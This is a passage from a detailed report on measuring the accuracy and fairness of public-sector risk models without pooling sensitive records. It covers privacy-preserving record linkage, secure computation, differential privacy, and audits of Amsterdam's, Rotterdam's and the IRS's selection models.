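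The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. In this table, "flagged" means rated medium or high risk on the general scale.

| Three-year outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested or returned to custody | 46.8% | 31.4% |
| Precision | 68% | 61% |
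| Recall | 70% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 11% |

Everyone in the sample had left prison, so the evaluators had outcomes for both flagged and unflagged people, which a bail court would not have for people it detained. They calculated the scores afterwards. PATTERN came into use only in January 2020, so no one in the sample had earned an earlier release because of a low score. The next year's sample includes people who may have been released earlier for that reason, and the pandemic changed releases and policing in the same months.

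The test found a racial difference that earlier rounds had also found. Among men with the same score on the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than White men to be rearrested or returned, so the scale overstated their risk. It understated the risk for Native American men by 12.5 points. On the separate scale for violent offences, Black men were instead 4.9 points more likely to be arrested than White men with the same score.

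The National Institute of Corrections points out that every recidivism rate is too low because these figures count arrests rather than offences. If police are quicker to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the general scale overstates their risk by more than 6.6 points.

In September 2023 the prison bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to record reconvictions, which might reduce this bias. But a conviction takes longer to appear than an arrest, and it still depends on the police having made an arrest. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, still described the outcome as an arrest or a return to custody.

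## Can accuracy be computed without handing over records?

To test PATTERN, evaluators needed prisoners' scores and arrest records in one file. Many agencies can't or won't pool their records, but measuring accuracy doesn't require it. Suppose a child-protection office and a hospital serve the same 10,000 children. The office's model flagged 1,000 of them, and the hospital treated 600 for an injury. If the agencies learn that 150 children are in both groups, they can calculate the rest of the confusion matrix by subtraction: 850 false positives, 450 false negatives and 8,550 true negatives.

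Only the 150 depends on both sets of records. The ways of finding it differ in how much each agency has to reveal.

| Technique | What leaves each agency | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Names and birth dates; flags or outcomes, sent separately | The third party's staff |
| Encoded identifiers | Scrambled names and birth dates; flags or outcomes, sent separately | Anyone who can unscramble the names |
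| Secure multi-party computation | Random-looking numbers | Server operators who pool what they hold |

### A trusted third party

An organisation that both agencies trust can match the records, as one did for Allegheny County and the Pittsburgh children's hospital. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) describes the usual safeguard, the separation principle, under which nobody sees names and sensitive facts together.

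Each agency sends a linkage team its record numbers, names and birth dates, but no flags or diagnoses. The team works out which records match, gives each matched pair a new number, and tells each agency the new numbers for its records. The agencies then send the flags and outcomes, labelled only with the new numbers, to a second team, which joins the two sets of data.

This procedure would reveal too much to the office in a model test. If the hospital submits only injured children, the office learns from every match that a particular child was injured. If the hospital submits all its patients, the office still learns which children have been there.

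Christen and colleagues describe a variant in which the linkage team sends its list of matches straight to the second team, and the agencies send that team the flags and outcomes for everyone. The agencies then learn nothing about individual children, but the second team holds data on people with no match. Measuring accuracy requires those people's data anyway, because a flagged child with no hospital record counts as a false positive.

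The second team works in a secure research environment, a closed computer system that only approved analysts can use. Staff check every result before it leaves. Evaluators need less data than most researchers. Two yes-or-no columns, one for the flag and one for the outcome, are enough, plus a column such as age group if they want to compare groups. People are hard to identify in a file like that.

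The linkage team, however, sees every name, and the fact that a name comes from a child-protection office is already sensitive. Trained staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may still look up a neighbour or former partner out of curiosity.

### Encoded identifiers

Agencies can hide names from the linkage team by encoding them with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of apparently random characters. The same text always gives the same string, and running the function backwards is impractical. But anyone could hash a list of common names and look for the results in the file. To prevent this, the agencies use a keyed hash, mixing a secret value into each name before hashing it and keeping that value from the linkage team.

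Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Privacy Preserving Record Linkage (PPRL)*, describe a trial of keyed hashes with a US health survey and a yearly census of people who earn research doctorates. The vendor's software gave 92.89% of the 827,558 records an identity number from a master list of people. That percentage includes any records that received the wrong number.

There was reason for doubt, because the agencies had submitted several versions of some people's names and a large share of these people ended up with more than one identity number. The vendor had already destroyed the encoded files, as the agreement required, so nobody could find out why.

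#### Codes that tolerate spelling mistakes

A keyed hash of "Katherine" looks nothing like a keyed hash of "Catherine". A Bloom filter solves this problem. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. The software cuts a name into overlapping pairs of letters, and each pair switches several bits to 1, at positions that a keyed hash determines. Names that share most of their letter pairs therefore share most of their 1s. The linkage team compares two filters with the Dice coefficient:

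similarity = 2 × number in common ÷ (number in the first + number in the second)

"Katherine" and "Catherine" have eight letter pairs each and seven in common, which gives 14/16, or 87.5%. Their filters will score about the same.

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, tried this method for the National Secure Data Service, a planned federal service for linking agencies' data. It matched the doctorate census against a list of National Science Foundation grant recipients. NORC's *PPRL2-23-N02* (2026) reports that it accepted pairs with a similarity of at least 83%. NORC estimated that 92.5% of the resulting links were correct and that it had found 91.5% of the true matches.

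These are estimates because NORC had no list of known matches to check against. Instead, it measured how often linked records agreed on the person's sex, which was not part of the code. A simple version of this calculation assumes that false matches agree half the time by chance. If 96% of links agree on sex, that implies 92% are correct and half of the other 8% agree by chance. But false matches tend to join people with similar first names, who are usually of the same sex, so the simple version would overestimate the share of correct links.

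The second estimate probably errs in the opposite direction, because NORC expected to find every grant holder who reported a degree from the years it studied, but some had earned their doctorates abroad and were never in the census.

At the same 91.5%, a linkage between the office and the hospital would miss about 13 of the 150 true positives.

#### Attacks on the codes

Bloom filters are useful because they give similar names similar codes, but this also makes them vulnerable. An attacker can guess that the most common code in a file belongs to the most common name. In a graph-matching attack, the attacker takes an ordinary list of names, such as a telephone directory, and draws a network in which lines connect similar names, then does the same for the encoded records. If the two lists cover similar people, the networks have similar shapes, and the attacker can line them up to see which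 name belongs to which code without knowing the secret value.

*Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017) used this idea to attack a linkage method from Britain's Office for National Statistics that paired coded names with a table showing how similar the names were. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022) studied how well such attacks work on encoded records in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*. Armknecht and Schäfer (2026) say recent research has found every standard encoding vulnerable except a Bloom filter with an extra scrambling step, and that the others should no longer be considered secure. Randomly flipping some of the bits does not reliably fix the problem, and Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026) describe its effect as "protecting the bits but not the people" in *The use of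 differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage*.

These attacks require access to the codes, so NORC matched them inside a secure research environment and deleted them before the analysis. It also built each code from several fields, which makes guessing harder. Encoding keeps a curious employee from reading names, but the agencies still have to trust the third party.

#### The Urban Institute's pilot

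Both of these trials used the doctorate census, which has little to do with public services. A project by the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, is closer to testing a benefits model. According to America's DataHub Consortium's *Linking State and Federal Data to Strengthen Federal Program Evaluation*, Urban was to link federal housing records with states' records of childcare vouchers between September 2025 and August 2026, for $857,534. The consortium, a public-private partnership that funds trials for the planned data service, wanted to know which housing tenants received vouchers, how much they used them, and whether the vouchers helped them stay in work.

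The Urban Institute found it hard to recruit states, which had few staff to spare. Agreements took longer than expected. The match was likely to depend heavily on addresses, because the states' other identifiers were incomplete. Much of the free software could not prepare addresses for encoding under certified security. While it waited for data, the team built the whole process with made-up records.

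According to America's DataHub Consortium (2025), the project's terms required a report on match quality, including estimates of precision and recall. The lessons Urban published from its first three quarters include neither estimate. Urban's results will probably be worse than NORC's, because people move more often than they change their names, and clerks write the same address in many ways.

### Secure multi-party computation

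Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them being able to read the data. With five children, for example, the office holds a 1 for each child it flagged and a 0 for the others, and the hospital holds a 1 for each child who was injured and a 0 for the others. A child is a true positive if both numbers are 1, so multiplying each child's two numbers and adding the five products gives the number of true positives.

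Three separately run servers do the computation. The office splits each flag into three digits, called shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the sum of all three ends in the flag's value. A flag of 1 might become 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21. The hospital splits its outcomes in the same way. Server 1 gets the first and second share of every number, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first. Any two shares are random digits, so the two that a server holds reveal nothing about the child.

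If the flag's shares are f1, f2 and f3 and the outcome's are y1, y2 and y3, multiplying (f1 + f2 + f3) by (y1 + y2 + y3) gives nine small products. Each server can calculate three of them:

Server 1: f1 × y1 + f1 × y2 + f2 × y1

Server 2: f2 × y2 + f2 × y3 + f3 × y2

Server 3: f3 × y3 + f3 × y1 + f1 × y3

The servers keep only the last digit of each result.

| Child | Flag | Its shares | Outcome | Its shares | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
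|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4, 9, 8 | 1 | 7, 2, 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3, 6, 2 | 0 | 5, 1, 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 7, 5, 8 | 1 | 6, 8, 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 5, 6 | 1 | 9, 3, 9 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2, 1, 7 | 0 | 8, 8, 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Last digit of total | | | | | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The three totals add up to 12, which ends in 2, so there are two true positives. The office knows that it flagged three children and the hospital knows that it treated three, so there is also one false positive, one false negative and one true negative.

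A server's total could reveal something about the shares the other servers lack, so each server disguises its total before announcing it. Each pair of servers agrees on a random digit, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. These digits cancel out when the totals are added together. Real systems use much larger numbers so that they can count more than nine people.

The two servers could read all the data if they pooled their shares, so the agencies have to choose operators who are unlikely to collude. The servers also have to match each child's flag to that child's outcome, which is fairly easy if both agencies use the same identity number. Secure computation can also match misspelled names with provable privacy, but Christen and colleagues note that this generally takes a great deal of computing and communication.

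#### Estonian students and their taxes

Estonia has used secure computation on real government records. Of the students who enrolled in information technology courses there between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that companies were hiring students before they finished. Checking this required records from both the education ministry and the tax board, but the law limits who may see personal tax data.

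*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two bodies split their data into shares and sent the shares to three servers. The state's information system authority ran one, the finance ministry's computing centre ran another, and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software, ran the third. The data consisted of 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records.

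Preparing and joining the records took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or about 16 days. A larger test file had taken only 60 hours on Cybernetica's own network, so the slower connections between the three sites probably caused much of the delay.

Mistakes wasted more time because nobody could look at the data. The software treated the sum of a known income and a blank one as unknown, so most students seemed to earn nothing. The team had to repeat six days of computing to fix this, then another eight because an analyst reran the old script. An analyst also assigned the wrong codes to the field that recorded whether each student was still studying, had quit or had graduated. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so the team noticed very late. The servers went offline on the agreed date before the analysts could redo everything, and some graphs were unusable.

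The country's data protection authority concluded that the study did not process personal data and needed no permission. Legal researchers at the University of Göttingen later agreed, but warned that each new study plan would need its own check, because a badly chosen query could still reveal facts about individuals. The ministry did disclose the students' identity numbers to the tax board, so that the board would not have to submit everyone's tax records, and this required a separate contract between them.

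The study found that bachelor's students in information technology did not work more than students in other subjects, although master's students did. This is some evidence against the universities' theory, at least for bachelor's students.

An employment office could use the same kind of calculation with tax records to check predictions of who will find a job. Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* describes a later Estonian study that compared the employment of special-needs pupils from general and special schools. Archer reports a US pilot that reproduced some of the Department of Education's student-aid statistics using data from two agencies.

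### What the totals can leak

Secure computation protects the input data, but the result can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose the office flagged three children in one age group and the calculation returns three true positives. The office knows who the three children are, so it learns that all of them were injured. If the result were zero, it would learn that none of them were.

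Comparing two results can also reveal one person's outcome. If one table shows ten injured children in a group of 40, and the next shows nine in the same group after one child has moved away, the child who left had been injured.

#### Leaving out small counts

The simplest defence is not to publish small numbers. Estonia's tax board requires groups of at least three people before it releases income data for research. An agency that hides one cell of a four-cell table must also hide at least one more number, because anyone with the total and the other three cells could work out the hidden one by subtraction.

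The Estonian team ran a second, conventional version of its study that kept only groups of at least three, and compared the results. The rule removed 10% to 30% of the students, depending on the group, and shifted estimates of how many students worked by 4% to 13%. Applying it to the tax data too would have removed 84% to 97%. In an earlier experiment reported by Bogdanov (2015), the tax board's procedure excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students. The rule drops people with unusual combinations of characteristics, so the remaining data are not representative. In a test of whether a model treats groups equally, it would remove the smallest groups first.

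#### Adding noise

An agency can instead publish every count after adding a random number to it:

published count = true count + noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The agency chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives better protection but more noise. Including any one person in the data, or leaving them out, changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 if ε is 1. This guarantee is called differential privacy.

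The noise is larger than t, in either direction, with probability e^(−εt), so it stays within about 3/ε 95% of the time. The table shows the effect on a published error rate if the size of the group is public.

| ε | Noise on the count of errors | Effect on the error rate, 40 people | Effect on the error rate, 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 either way | Up to 7.5 points | Up to 0.075 points |
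| 0.5 | Up to 6 either way | Up to 15 points | Up to 0.15 points |
| 0.1 | Up to 30 either way | Up to 75 points | Up to 0.75 points |

Suppose the model was wrong about 10 of the 40 people, an error rate of 25%. With an ε of 1, the published rate will usually be between 17.5% and 32.5%. That may be tolerable, because chance alone already gives the error rate of a group this small a margin of about 13 points either way. With an ε of 0.1, the published rate is useless for this group but still accurate for a group of 4,000.

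Comparisons between small groups are affected more, because both figures contain noise. With an ε of 0.5, two groups of 40 with the same error rate would appear at least 10 percentage points apart more than a quarter of the time.

Every further release weakens the protection, since the values of ε add up. An agency that allows a total ε of 1 can publish one table at 1 or ten at 0.1 each. An evaluator who wants monthly figures, or results for several thresholds, therefore gets noisier answers than one who needs a single table. The Estonian software could add such noise, but the team wanted results that were as accurate as possible, so it relied on limiting the statisticians to the queries in an agreed plan.

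### Problems that encryption does not solve

Secure computation gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation on the same data, so it doesn't correct errors in the records. If a child with a broken wrist never went to the hospital, the hospital's file contains a 0 for that child, and the 0 is still wrong after it is split into three shares. Secure computation can also make poor labels harder to discover, because nobody can read a sample of the secret-shared files to check them, the way UCLA's staff read patients' charts.

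The agencies may also define the outcome differently. In the trial with the doctorate census, Mathematica, which analysed the data, checked the links by testing whether people who reported a doctorate in the health survey also appeared in the census. But the census file covered only research doctorates from US institutions between 2012 and 2022. From 2021 the health survey also put doctorates and professional degrees, such as a physician's, in one category. Many people who reported a degree could therefore have no match in the census, however good the linkage was. Meyer and colleagues give these mismatches as a possible reason fewer records linked than expected. An evaluator who compares an office's "neglect" with a hospital's "injury" has the same problem.

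An agency can also refuse. Estonian data owners may deny access if extracting the data is too much work or seems risky, even when the data protection authority has approved the study. The finance ministry's computing centre reviewed the source code before agreeing to take part, and explaining the technology to the officials involved took several months. In the United States, the two statistical agencies responsible for the health survey and the doctorate census took about ten months to negotiate their agreement.

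## How do outside auditors work without the outcome records?

Agencies can offer each other something in return for records, but journalists, campaigners and academics who want to test a public model rarely can. They usually begin with a public records request, and what they can find out depends on what the agency hands over.

| What the auditor gets | Example | What the auditor can work out | What stays unknown |
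|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Denmark's benefit fraud models | Which facts can raise a score | How often the model flags anyone, and how often it is right |
| The model | A Dutch fraud scorecard | The score of any invented person | How many real people have that score |
| The model and its training data | Rotterdam | Which groups in the data get high scores | Whether the high scores were right |
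| Totals that the agency computes | Amsterdam | Error rates for each group | Whether the agency computed them correctly |

Amnesty International spent more than two years investigating Denmark's benefits agency with little more than documents. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, the agency supplied redacted design papers but refused to release code or data or to take part in a joint audit. It argued that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. The papers showed that one model scores people on their "foreign affiliation", measured by ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, which is enough to raise concerns about discrimination but not to measure it.

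Amnesty also asked for outcomes broken down by demographic group. The agency replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it overwrites its list of high-risk cases. If so, the agency itself cannot test its old flags.

For a simple points system, the documents contain the whole model. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how the newsroom used freedom of information laws to obtain a scorecard that Dutch municipalities used on benefit claimants. Anyone with the scorecard can add up the points for an invented claimant, but the scorecard contains no information about real ones.

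### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

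Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of what happened. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The outcome label was whether the case had been "investigation worthy", a judgement the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than 50% of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people.

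Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a careful way to measure how often flags were wrong. But the experts did not re-investigate any unflagged applications, not even a random sample, so the city could not measure recall.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It can be calculated from the flagged cases and the size of the group, so the missing checks did not affect it. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city had also tested its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged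 Dutch people and women more often.

#### Reweighting

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a simplified, invented example, the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and caseworkers judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications worth investigating. The city counts each of those 40 Western applications 1.25 times and each of those 60 non-Western ones 0.83 times. For applications that were in order, it uses 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 applications worth investigating and 50 in order, so the model gains little from facts that mainly indicate nationality.

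This worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

#### The pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed.

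The extra investigations are easy to explain, because a model trained on data in which half the cases are problems gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the difference would be 22%. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

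In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the tool, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the city's claims that it treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do.

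### One table, two verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the model before reweighting:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

A critic can point out that, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The model's owner can reply that flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, so the model was if anything too hard on the Dutch. Both are right because the two groups have different recorded base rates. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy".

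With p for the base rate and FDR for the false discovery rate, the measures are linked by

false positive rate = recall × p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR)

If the model had the same recall (60%) and the same false discovery rate (one third) in both groups, these base rates would still give it a false positive rate of 27% for Dutch applicants and 44% for the others. A model that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three measures when base rates differ. However, a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it argues that narrowing one gap always widens another.

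The owner's defence depends heavily on the labels being correct. If caseworkers were wrong about one in eleven or so of the flags they confirmed on non-Dutch applicants, and right about all those they confirmed on Dutch applicants, the two false discovery rates would be equal. The city had no independent record to check this against.

The false positive rates are even less certain, because they depend on labels for unflagged applications. Where experts re-investigate only flagged cases, those labels have to come from the caseworkers' original decisions. If every unflagged application had been in order, the false positive rates would be 17% and 27%. The recorded base rates are also many times higher than the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the table probably describes a set of cases with unusually many problems, and the gaps among ordinary applicants could be quite different.

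### Sending the code to the data

Amsterdam released the model and its code soon after Lighthouse Reports asked for them in 2023, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Under an agreement between the two, the reporters wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. The city held both the scores and the labels, so it did not need the secure computation that two agencies might use if each held only one.

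The reporters received confusion matrices for eight characteristics, including gender, Dutch citizenship and full-time parenthood. The matrices covered the past investigations, the trial run and the pilot, each before and after reweighting, which makes 48 combinations. An auditor can calculate any error rate from the four cells of a confusion matrix. DWP's fairness assessment, by comparison, gives only the ratios that the department chose.

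With this access, the reporters found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that reweighting had widened this gap. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

#### What the auditors took on trust

The reporters could not see the records, so the city could have sent them wrong or invented numbers. They found no sign of this, and the totals largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. An auditor can also check totals against each other. For example, the wrongly flagged men and women in a dataset must add up to the same number as the wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. These checks can reveal careless errors, but not a mislabelled case or a missing file.

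More worrying, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the split between training and test cases. Models usually do better on cases they were trained on, so a few training cases in the test set would make the model look more accurate than it is. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same. The city could have avoided both problems by saving a copy of the data and a list of the test cases when it trained the model.

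Totals also limit auditors to the questions they thought to ask. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 200 people, of whom 100 were women and 100 were not Dutch. The number of non-Dutch women among them could be anything from 0 to 100. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off. To test that, the reporters would have needed a separate table for migrant women.

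Lighthouse Reports spent eight months on its tests. It believes the arrangement was the first of its kind and could become a template for other public models. But this approach only works if the agency is willing to cooperate, and Amsterdam did so when it was confident that its model was fair.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's auditors had records of real people but no outcomes, almost the reverse of what Amsterdam's auditors had. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' notes on people's appearance.

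Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of public bodies for their models, and only Rotterdam agreed to hand over the model file. The city refused to release the training data and instead sent charts showing how each variable was distributed. The reporters found the real rows of data, without names, in the code behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident.

Because the reporters had the model and the data, they could test the model without outcome records. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Nothing else differed, so any difference in scores came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. A copy in which everyone spoke poor Dutch produced about 2.2 times as many flags as one in which everyone spoke it well.

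The method can create unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler, whose scores mean little. The reporters reduced this risk by comparing the results with the scores of the real people in the data. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data overall. But giving everyone one child, and changing nothing else, raised the number of high scores only slightly. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that go with having children.

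None of this shows whether the flags were wrong. The city withheld the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels, so the reporters could not tell whether mothers with high scores had broken the rules more often than other people with the same scores.

The reporters learned little about accuracy, and what they did learn came from the city's own documents. About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, knowingly or not, compared with about 21% in a random sample that Rotterdam investigated. The city also calculated that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. If that held for the top tenth of the ranking, precision was about 32% and recall about 15%.

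The training data also revealed an undocumented flaw. Age was by far the most important variable, and being young raised a person's score, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set would have had about 880.

Rotterdam had written a script to test whether the model singled out certain groups, but admitted never using it. It suspended the model in 2021, before the reporters published, and accepted their findings on bias.

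### Race in American tax audits

Amsterdam could break its totals down by nationality because it records nationality. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not record race, so it could not provide a breakdown by race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated one in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The team got this access partly because it included IRS and Treasury staff, so the study was not wholly an outside audit.

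#### Estimating race from a name and an address

The method starts from the share of the population that is Black and adjusts it for each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, and a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people, her surname twice as common and her neighbourhood four times. The odds that she is Black are 12/88 × 24, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and places are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, partly because relatives often live near each other.

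To check the estimates, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, where many people state their race. The estimated probabilities followed the true shares fairly closely, but seemed slightly too low for people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system.

#### Two estimates that err in opposite directions

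Accurate race probabilities don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap in audit rates. In this invented example, taxpayers fall into two groups with different estimated probabilities of being Black, and those probabilities are exactly right.

| Probability of being Black | Taxpayers | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Audit rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 4% | 2% | 3.6% |
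| 20% | 10,000 | 3% | 1% | 1.4% |

The IRS audits 3.8% of Black taxpayers and 1.2% of other taxpayers, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. But the researchers can see only the last column.

One way to estimate the gap is to count each taxpayer as 80% or 20% Black. This gives 1.3 points, which is too low, because it counts some audits of Black people as audits of non-Black people with similar names and addresses. The other way is to draw a straight line through the last column. The audit rate rises by 2.2 points as the probability of being Black rises by 60 points, so it would rise by 3.7 points from 0% to 100%. That is too high, because part of the rise in this example comes from people in the 80% group facing more audits whether they are Black or not.

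The true gap lies between the two estimates if both patterns hold. Elzayn and colleagues tested for the patterns using the North Carolina voters and found both among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. They could not confirm the upper limit for people who did not claim the credit.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as others. Among EITC claimants the ratio was between 2.9 and 4.4.

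#### What the random audits added

Ordinary audits can't explain this gap, because the returns they cover aren't a random sample. The IRS's random research audits, which check a return almost line by line, avoid this problem. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used them in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* to show that underreporting becomes more common as income rises, even though the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

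Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They knew the true errors of the EITC claimants in this sample, and simulated different rules for selecting 1.45% of those claimants for audit, which was the actual audit rate.

| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
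| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The main IRS programme for these claimants targets credits that people should not have received, often because a child did not qualify. The largest underpayments come from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black. The choice of label therefore produced much of the disparity, as it did with the hospital software that predicted cost.

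Prediction errors seem to add to the racial gap in audit rates. The actual gap, about two percentage points, is nearly twice what it would be if the IRS could perfectly identify overclaimed credits. One likely reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's details for children whom Black taxpayers claim. The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the simulated rules are only stand-ins for it, but the rule based on predicted overclaims came close to the real audit rates.

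Looking for all underpaid tax would find more money, but it would involve more expensive audits. The IRS spends about $370 to audit an EITC claimant with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other EITC claimants.

#### How the IRS responded

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel (2023) told Congress that the agency's own work had "validated" the general findings. He promised far fewer mail audits of people who claim such credits, and said the IRS had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. In an earlier letter, Werfel stressed that the IRS used estimated race only to study past audits and would never use it to choose whom to audit.

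The IRS did cut EITC audits, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). The agency also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two machine-learning models, one of which covers business expenses. But it had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. After the inspector general objected, the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the people it audits every year, using the same kind of estimate from names and addresses.

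GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found a problem with the IRS's outcome labels. The IRS judges its audit selection partly by the share of audits that lead to no change in the tax due. When a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters, the IRS disallows the claim and records a change, so the audit counts as a success. MiDAS had a similar flaw. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and the agency uses past results to plan new audits, so it may keep selecting the kinds of people who don't reply. GAO recommended calculating the measure without these cases. The IRS agreed, and in January 2025 it said it would do so that June.

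The agency also faces pressure in the other direction. An advisory subcommittee's letter to the Treasury Department (2024) said reports on improper payments had led Congress and government auditors to push for more EITC audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS then lost thousands of auditors and other staff in fiscal 2025. Those losses make $370 audits harder to afford. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mainly on those two groups. Figures by income can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed. To show that, the IRS would have to publish the yearly estimates it promised the inspector general.

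## Which laws block the use of outcome records, and which allow it?

Data protection law barred Amsterdam from sharing its case records with journalists, so city officials had to run the journalists' tests for them. But few privacy laws prohibit accuracy tests themselves. Under most, whether records can be joined depends on whether the purpose is to decide something about a person or to measure how well a programme works.

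### Deciding about a person or measuring a programme

Suppose a benefits agency joins its 10,000 claims to the tax office's wage records and finds 500 claimants who earned more than they declared. It could stop their payments. It could also count how many of them its model had flagged, record the recall and delete the joined file. Both uses need the same records and matching software.

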